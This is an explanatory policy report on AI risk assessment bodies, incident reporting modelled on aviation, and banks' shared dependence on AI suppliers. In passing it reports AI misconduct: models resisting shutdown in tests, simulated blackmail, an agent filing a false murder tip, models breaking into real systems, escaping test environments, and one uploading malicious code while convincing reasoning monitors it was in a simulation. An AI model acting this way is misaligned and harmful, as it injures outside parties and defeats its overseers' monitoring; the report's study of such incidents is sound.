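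The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. AI has two much newer examples. The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments backed a review of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members set out their first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

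| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Governments approve an outline that experts draft | Governments set a broad remit; the chair and writers decide the rest | A General Assembly resolution sets limits; the members decide the rest |
| Who picks the authors | An elected bureau, mostly from nominees of governments | The chair, with a secretariat | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
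| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The chair and writers, after comments from government nominees | The members, by broad consensus |
| Time between full reports | Six or seven years | About a year | A year |
| Policy recommendations | None, by mandate | None | None, by mandate |

### Who asks the questions and who answers them

If governments choose the questions, as they do at the IPCC, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but any government can try to keep an awkward subject out. The UN panel's scope already has one such gap. Its founding resolution confines it to non-military matters, so it leaves out chemical and biological misuse wherever that touches the military domain. Military and non-military risks overlap, since a model that could help a lone attacker could also help a state laboratory.

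Choosing authors is harder, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by the research fellow Tony Oweke, counts four panel members out of 40 who work mainly for large American technology firms. Oweke doubts that the panel can avoid the industry's influence. The panel answers that members serve in a personal capacity and have full discretion over the text. That addresses formal instructions from an employer, but members can still be careful about their employer's interests without being told to. If the panel left out everyone from industry, though, outsiders would have to guess at things that insiders know.

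Governments agreed fairly easily to keep the companies at a distance but fought over their own role. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any such role for governments. The resulting resolution did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, all member governments meet to decide their rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

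### Grading the evidence

IPCC authors rate how much good evidence supports a finding and how well that evidence agrees, then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Where they can, they also give a probability in fixed words, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, found that people in 24 countries read sentences with these words as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error.

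The UN panel's preliminary report has no confidence scale. Its final chapter lists gaps in the evidence, but elsewhere readers have to judge how sure the members are from wording that varies. One chapter refers to documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, while a later box notes that some experts contest this reading of recent cases. The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body of the report, the finding covers only the United States and starts from 1940. Neither slip matters much by itself, but a confidence scale and another round of review tend to catch such slips.

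Uncertainty scales don't prevent every error. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a magazine interview, by way of a campaign group's report. A reviewer questioned it, but it still passed review, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010.

AI assessors run a greater risk of this kind because so much of their evidence has never been reviewed by a journal. For example, the UN panel's account of what recent models can do in cyberattacks draws on an announcement by Anthropic, which built the model, and a post by Mozilla, which used it to find bugs in Firefox. Assessors can't realistically refuse such sources, because if they waited for journals, their assessment would be out of date by the time it was published. But they could note who produced the evidence for each important finding and whether anyone else has checked it, which would take very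 little work.

### Outside review and government approval

The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change drew about 78,000 review comments, and the authors had to respond to each. After the review, governments meet in a plenary session and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They accept the full report without rewriting it.

The argument for this procedure is that a government can't easily dismiss a text it has agreed to. The risk is that governments will remove whatever they dislike. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, a 2016 paper by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared drafts with final versions. Summaries generally grew, by 17% to 53% in recent reports, and in the one summary tracked from start to finish, most changes came before the plenary began. But politically sensitive passages shrank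 when governments could not agree on them. For example, Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 chapter on international cooperation, reported that delegates deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject, although the chapter itself survived.

This result is uncomfortable for people working on AI governance, because they would especially want a frank summary of international cooperation. Approval also does not always bind the governments that give it. In October 2018 the IPCC's members approved the summary of a report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later four of those members, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming the report.

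Both AI bodies let the experts decide the text. This makes a yearly report possible, but it also makes the result easier for reluctant governments to ignore. The United States had already voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026. As a compromise, governments could comment in writing and the experts could publish their replies, so that officials are heard but cannot veto the text. Line-by-line approval seems worthwhile only for findings that will still be true when delegates finish approving them.

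### Whether to recommend anything

The strongest case for making recommendations is that countries with few specialists may not know what to do with a list of findings. But a recommendation also gives anyone who dislikes it a reason to distrust the evidence. All three bodies have chosen not to make recommendations, and the UN panel borrows the IPCC's description of its work as policy-relevant but not prescriptive.

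The United Nations report doesn't entirely keep to the formula. It describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. These may be good ideas, but a body that needs to look independent of the UN should be especially careful about recommending more work for it.

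### The evidence dilemma and the pace of updates

Both AI bodies describe an "evidence dilemma." Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act on thin evidence may entrench measures that turn out not to work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel gives more weight to the risk of waiting, warning that the evidence may arrive too late to use.

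The dilemma is worst for fast or irreversible harms. By contrast, hospitals that begin measuring how well clinicians detect tumours without software lose little by waiting a year for results before changing routines. An assessment can help by stating, for each risk, what further evidence to expect, when it might arrive and what could happen in the meantime. A government can then at least tell whether waiting will produce useful evidence.

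More frequent publication also helps. Bengio and colleagues issued two short "key updates" between their first two full editions of January 2025 and February 2026, covering new capabilities in October 2025 and safeguards in November. The UN panel can publish thematic briefs between annual reports, and lists child safety, the environment and financial markets as possible subjects. A brief on financial markets could examine in detail the shared dependence on a few models, which the preliminary report hardly covers. Briefs are quicker to produce partly because, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes, they go through less scientific scrutiny. Because the subject changes monthly, they may matter more than the annual reports. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*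 web page.

### Two accounts of the same risks

The two bodies give different impressions of the risk of losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely this outcome was. Five months later, the United Nations panel offered no such reassurance. Its members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The two accounts are compatible, but because the first begins with the limits of current models and the second with the lack of reliable controls, an official who read only one could come away much more or much less worried.

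The two assessments differ on biological weapons mostly in what they report. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help a novice make such weapons. The UN panel accepts that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but lists the size of the danger among the things scientists don't yet understand.

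The two reports agree most closely on jobs. Both find early signs of trouble for young workers in some occupations exposed to AI, but no clear effect on overall employment. The UN panel also compares a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among exposed American workers aged 22 to 25 with Danish data showing almost no effect, and takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. That may well be true, but only the American figure is limited to one age group, so the difference might have little to do with the countries.

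The two bodies sensibly share work, but when they rely on the same review, their agreement doesn't count as two independent findings. The UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma itself, and lists it twice in its references. Bengio also chairs one body and co-chairs the other, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

### Disputes over the UN panel's definition and tone

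In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI. The 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, refers to "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio argues that policies based on this wording will overlook the people responsible, and partly blames Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers didn't expect.

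This goes too far as a description of the whole report. Elsewhere the panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and points out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The OECD also dropped "human-defined" in 2023, well before the panel existed, so Bengio's influence is a weak explanation for that part of the change. The practical worry is better founded, because lawmakers copy definitions more readily than chapters. The EU, for example, based the definition in its AI Act on the OECD's.

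The launch also raised the question of how far a scientific body's leaders and sponsors should press its conclusions. UN News' *'The science is here'* quotes Secretary-General Guterres telling governments "do not wait" and Ressa calling the risks already "too high". The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, described the realities in the report as "independently verified", which overstates the panel's work. Its members reviewed other people's research, and they complain in the report that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

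### Evidence that developers withhold

Careful grading can't make up for evidence that the assessors can't see. The clearest recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. If the speedup is large, regulators and assessment bodies have less time than they think.

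*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They based this partly on a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Changing only the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved that figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI itself accounted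 for roughly 80% of the increase in speed.

Because the range is so wide, the remaining evidence matters a great deal, but most of it is missing. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

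METR did secure the right to disclose when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silence. Anthropic's August report shows why outside access was worth having. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version added that the company might plausibly have passed that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

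A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same heading and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that a company may have good reasons not to publish such material, but did not accept that those reasons justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in private.

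Byrne has the stronger argument, at least in principle. Anthropic's secrecy has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, because a leak would help its rivals and might speed up the whole field. That is a reason to choose readers carefully. An assessment body could do so by appointing a few members, bound by confidentiality, to read the withheld evidence and report only whether it supports the published conclusion. Without a similar arrangement, its authors have to treat METR's finding as the testimony of a competent witness. IPCC rules would not let them go much further, because those rules require authors to make unpublished sources available to reviewers.

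Some reports are redacted less than this. METR said that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) altogether, but it removed nothing. However, the developer decides each time and can also decline to take part. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An assessment that relies on voluntary access will therefore contain the most information about the companies and subjects that developers were willing to open up.

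### Whether assessments change policy

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) provides the usual framework for this question. Drawing on case studies of environmental and agricultural problems, it argues that expert knowledge influences decisions when its users find it credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to a choice they face) and legitimate (produced fairly, with respect for their interests). Efforts to strengthen one quality often weaken another. For instance, approving a report line by line may make it more legitimate but also delay it, which makes it less salient. Users may also judge the same process differently. The government of Barbados may consider a panel legitimate because every region has members on it, while the US government may consider the same panel overreach.

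In *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (2016), Stephen Posner and colleagues roughly tested the framework by comparing 15 projects around the world that had given decision-makers similar information about the benefits of nature. They found that legitimacy was associated with policy impact more often than credibility or salience was. The evidence is suggestive at best, since there were only 15 cases and no random assignment. Still, it counts in favour of the UN panel's broad membership, which a reader interested only in technical quality might see as a drawback.

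The IPCC's influence is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how climate diplomacy would have gone without it. Researchers mostly trace particular decisions back through documents and interviews, which can show that officials used a report but seldom what they would have done otherwise. In Britain, the link was unusually direct. A week after the IPCC published its 1.5°C report in October 2018, ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change, a statutory adviser, whether the country's target should change. The committee recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. The IPCC supplied evidence without making a recommendation, and a national body with a mandate to give advice turned that evidence into a proposal. Few countries have a similar division of labour for AI.

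Experiments provide firmer evidence on the narrower question of whether officials act on research they hear about. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues randomly chose some Brazilian mayors to hear about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This suggests that officials will act on evidence, at least when the measure is cheap, they benefit from it and someone explains it to them in person. Most findings about systemic AI risk meet none of these conditions.

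## Collecting reports of incidents and near misses

An assessment body can review only what somebody noticed and wrote down. When an AI system fails, the only record may be in a company's private logs, and a near miss leaves no victim to complain. A reporting system therefore needs rules on which events count, who must report them, to whom and how fast, and whether people who report are protected from punishment. Someone also has to analyse the reports and get the lessons to people who can use them. The United States settled most of these questions for aviation in the 1970s, after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented.

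### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to receive the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting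 System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, whether or not it broke a rule. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who broke a rule inadvertently if they report within 10 days and have had no violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and signs of incompetence. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement except in cases of accidents or crimes.

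Two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever can fix it. They sometimes phone the reporter for details. Then they remove everything that identifies the reporter, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity in more than 1.4 million reports. The drawback is that nobody can ask the reporter another question years later.

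By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, 106,087 of them in that year. It had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. In 2023, for instance, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather, and the FAA agreed to correct a chart that didn't match the one its controllers used. NASA can't order these fixes. It also publishes a monthly newsletter about mistakes people have reported, which has about 33,200 email subscribers.

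Reading all these reports costs money. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest some years ago that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept increasing. At that time the staff fully processed only about 20% of them.

### Whether reporting made flying safer

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A rise can mean more danger, more flights or an easier reporting form. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article for aviation professionals, warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it isn't.

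Better evidence comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between the US government and the industry that began in the late 1990s. According to a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, one set of teams studies accidents and incidents to find what contributed to them, a second develops safety measures, and a third tracks whether the measures work and watches for new risks. Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

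The FAA attributes this drop to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and their effects can't be cleanly separated. For example, CAST recommended equipment that warns crews when they are about to hit the ground, and a regulation issued in 2000 required airlines to fit it. CAST also began after several terrible crashes in the mid-1990s, so some improvement might have followed by luck alone. Voluntary reports are only one of CAST's sources, so their share of the 83% drop is even harder to isolate. Still, NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety regulator, credits them with better training and maintenance procedures, and the individual repairs that follow NASA's alerts are easy to trace. This is decent evidence that reporting helps, but it doesn't show by how much.

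Collecting reports also only helps if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport 15,214 times in a little over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The evidence of danger existed before the crash, in one of the most thoroughly monitored industries in the world.

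### A shared catalogue of software flaws

Cybersecurity specialists mostly report flaws that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has given each publicly known flaw its own identifier. Before that, two security firms might use different names for the same flaw, leaving a customer unsure whether there were two problems to fix. Hundreds of organisations now issue the identifiers under common rules. Researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw privately first, so that a fix is ready when the flaw becomes public.

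A similar catalogue for AI would let a bank and a hospital discover that their separate failures came from the same model. It would be harder to maintain, because faults in a model are less definite than faults in ordinary code. A prompt that defeats a safeguard may work nine times out of ten and then stop working after an update.

CVE also shows the risk of relying on one funder. The US government funds it through a contract with MITRE, a non-profit organisation. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day, and the government extended it by eleven months at the last moment. Some of the programme's board members announced an independent foundation to take it over, and in May the European Union opened its own vulnerability database. More funders would make the service safer, but several competing catalogues could bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to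 end. A related service had already run into trouble in early 2024, when the US standards agency NIST, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries, slowed its work and let thousands of entries pile up.

### What AI laws require

Three laws now set reporting duties for developers of the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
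| When it applies | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers |
| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Broadly similar to California |
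| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is setting up an office in its financial regulator |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The EU's voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Until the first summary appears, the public can't tell whether developers have reported anything.

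All three laws concentrate on harm that has already happened, while most of the reports NASA collects describe near misses. California's clause on deceptive models comes closest to covering these, but it leaves out deception during tests designed to provoke it. The laws also place the duty to report on developers. A hospital that notices a pattern of errors in a general-purpose model has no duty under these provisions to tell anyone, even though it may be the first to see the problem.

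The OECD has tried to make incident reports comparable. Its common reporting framework of February 2025 lists 29 pieces of information to record about an incident, including what happened, when, and how severe the harm was. Seven of the 29 are mandatory for anyone using the framework. The framework is voluntary and creates no duty to report. But if governments adopted it, a regulator in Brussels could tell when a report from California described an event it already knew about.

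For now, the public record depends mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm that volunteers submit and editors check. The OECD's monitor scans the news and uses AI to write summaries. One of its entries, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes simulations in which a model resorted to blackmail and cheating, and notes that no real-world harm occurred. This is worth recording as a hazard, but anyone who counts entries to see whether AI is causing more harm will also be counting laboratory findings.

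### How a false police tip went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

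The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Officials criticised the company for taking two months, The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports, but the dates show a delay of 81 days. Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, the model had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data without the required token or fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

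The company had been looking for incidents since July, but in stages, starting with the most dangerous tests.

| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests | Three cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April |
| August | Transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth break-in, from January |
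| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which it examined more closely | The same four, and nothing else as severe |
| By 9 October | Less severe cases in runs where the model could have reached the internet | The police tip and the other cases in the October report |

Searching for the worst cases first makes sense, and the January break-in was far more serious than a tip that ended up as spam. But Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in. In a September follow-up to its first disclosure, Anthropic said it noticed the missing transcripts only while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. So the prospect of an outside investigation improved the company's own search before the investigation had properly begun.

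Those affected noticed even less. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. A police force that receives a junk tip has little reason to suspect an AI model. Automatic monitoring also has gaps. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the old transcripts, those that checked the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that worried the company most. In that incident, a model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that explanation.

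None of the legal deadlines would have helped Philadelphia. Nobody was hurt, so the tip falls well short of California's definition, and even the four break-ins probably do. California's and New York's deadlines also start only once a developer has discovered an incident or determined that one occurred, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has no deadline to meet.

Outsiders also can't tell how common such behaviour is. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The UK AI Security Institute did better with an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Cyber Daily reports that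 the activity happened on 28 July and the institute published on 4 August. The institute had run the test 122 times and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute's technical report also listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute had a much smaller job because it was examining one recent test, but other laboratories can compare their own results with its figure of 10 runs out of 122.

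### Adapting the aviation model to AI

Reporting rules for AI should require developers to search for incidents as well as report them. A regulator could require developers to keep logs of tests and internal use, examine a random sample within, say, 30 days, and publish how many logs they examined and what they found. The sample should be random because a search aimed at the most dangerous tests will miss surprises elsewhere, such as in a small model filling in forms. A random sample would also give some idea of how often incidents occur, which a search for the worst cases cannot.

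Faster reports tend to be less accurate, so a system should ask for a short notice first and a full analysis later. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to act as their developers intend. In September, after more tests, it concluded that two kinds of misalignment had contributed: reckless pursuit of the task and biased reading of the evidence. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. If Anthropic had issued only the July notice, other companies might have fixed their network settings and done nothing more.

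People should be able to report near misses without going to the agency that fines their employer. The European AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the law. The FAA gave up that combination in 1976, when NASA began collecting reports for it. An AI safety institute could play NASA's role, since it has the technical staff and usually can't punish anyone. But it needs developers' goodwill, so it might hesitate to issue a warning that embarrasses one of them.

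Protection from punishment fits some AI cases well. The July incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor over whether the test machines had internet access, which is the kind of honest mistake the aviation waiver covers. A waiver would be much harder to justify for a company that knowingly skipped a safety test, and aviation's rule would exclude that too. The FAA also supports reporting programmes inside companies, usually with a labour union as a partner. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. AI developers could set up similar programmes for their engineers and contractors.

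Confidentiality will be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA can keep a pilot's identity secret because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a report that one of their models had uploaded malicious code would be easy to trace to its developer. Including reports from hospitals, banks and other users would make the source somewhat harder to identify. It would also bring in the people most likely to notice problems with a model in daily use.

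Companies can learn quickly from each other's incidents when they publish them. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic voluntarily began its own review two days later and had found three incidents by the following day. An anonymised annual summary, like the one California plans, would arrive too late and probably contain too little detail to prompt such a review.

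Combining reports that look trivial alone may be the most valuable step for systemic risk. If ten banks each report a small error in the same week, an analyst who sees all ten can ask whether they use the same model. NASA already merges several reports of one event into a single record. Combined reports would still miss slow harms, such as clinicians' loss of skill, which never produce an incident to report.

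### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Comparing two incomplete databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check how many in the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database lists 120 AI incidents from a given year, another lists 80, and 24 appear in both. The first database therefore contains 24 of the second's 80 entries, or 30%. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should contain about 30% of all incidents as well, which puts the total at 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400. As a formula:

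estimated total = (entries in first × entries in second) ÷ entries in both = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

Together the databases hold 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so the estimate implies that 224 went unrecorded.

The true number would probably be higher. The formula assumes that an incident's presence in one database makes it no more likely to appear in the other, but both rely heavily on the news. An incident that makes headlines around the world will probably end up in both, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If two independent databases of the same sizes had shared only 12 entries, the estimate would have been 800.

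Incidents that never reach the press are a worse problem, because if both databases use only press reports, the method can at best estimate how many incidents the press covered. It would give the same 400 whether the year had 500 incidents or 5,000. The Philadelphia tip could not have entered either kind of database before October, because the only people who could have reported it didn't know that an AI model had sent it.

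The estimate can also be too high. If one database covers mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese, they will share few entries. They will also appear to share fewer entries than they do if editors fail to recognise one incident under two descriptions, which is a good reason to use common identifiers and the OECD's shared list of details. A better estimate would come from comparing sources that collect incidents in different ways, such as confidential reports from a developer's staff and a random audit of its logs.

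## Measuring shared dependence on the same AI systems

Incident reports can reveal that several firms share a faulty model, but only after it has failed them. Spotting the weakness earlier requires knowing which firms rely on which AI systems and what would stop working without them. Financial supervisors have had the most practice at this, because the 2008 crisis showed them that a financial system can be fragile even when most of its institutions look sound.

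### Safe firms in a fragile system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time, checking whether each had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to survive its own bad loans. They tended to miss how one bank's sensible precaution could hurt the others. For example, a bank short of cash can sell some of its bonds, but if fifty banks hold the same bonds and all sell in the same week, the price collapses and banks that had been sound get into trouble.

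Macroprudential supervision tries to find and limit such risks across the whole financial system. *House price booms and policy choices* (Fell, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), recounts that authorities had few tools for this before the crisis and many more afterwards. They can now require banks to hold extra capital and keep assets they can sell quickly, and they can cap how much households borrow. The European Union also set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010 to watch the system and issue warnings.

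Banks that share an AI model have much the same problem as banks that hold the same bonds.

### What three suppliers do to the odds

Suppose three AI providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's banks, and each fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the market shares, which gives 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. A single supplier would score 10,000. In a second case, 100 equally reliable providers each serve 1% of banks. A third case has the same 100 providers, but they all run on one cloud service that fails on 0.1% of days.

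| | Three providers | 100 providers | 100 providers on one cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index for AI providers | 3,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Average share of banks without their AI | 1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Days when at least one provider's banks lose their AI | 3% | 63% | 63% |
| Days when half or more of all banks lose it | 1% | Practically none | 0.1% |
| Days when every bank loses it | 0.0001% | Practically none | 0.1% |

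A supervisor who checked each bank separately would see no difference between three AI providers and 100 separate ones, because each bank loses its AI on 1% of days either way. Concentration even has an advantage, since with three providers no bank loses its AI on 97% of days, while with 100 at least one bank does on most days. But with three providers, half the banks or more lose their AI at the same time on three or four days a year.

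The index is useful here because it determines how widely the damage swings around its average. If p is the chance that a provider fails on a given day,

variance of the share of banks affected = p × (1 − p) × index ÷ 10,000

The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 6.1 percentage points with three providers and 1.0 with 100 separate providers.

The "half or more" figure is easy to misread because a small shift in market share can change it sharply. If one bank in a hundred moved from the largest provider to the second, the shares would be 49%, 31% and 20%. The chance of losing half the banks would fall from 1% to 0.03%, because no single provider's failure would affect half of them, yet 49% of banks would still go down together on 1% of days. A supervisor should look at the whole range of outcomes rather than set a target at one cut-off.

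The shared cloud service matters more than this. The concentration index for AI providers stays low, at 100, but every bank in the country now loses its AI about once every three years. Measuring concentration among models alone would not detect this risk.

### What to count

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published the most detailed plan for collecting such figures in October 2025. The plan, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, draws on a survey of FSB members that received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It separates direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxy indicators, which give indirect evidence when no direct figure is available.

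| What supervisors want to know | Direct evidence | Indirect or public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much firms use AI | Inventories of uses, by activity, type of AI and importance | Patent applications, job advertisements, technology spending |
| How much they depend on the same suppliers | Number of critical services resting on one supplier; reports of supplier failures | Price and performance of rival models, as a sign of how easily firms could switch |
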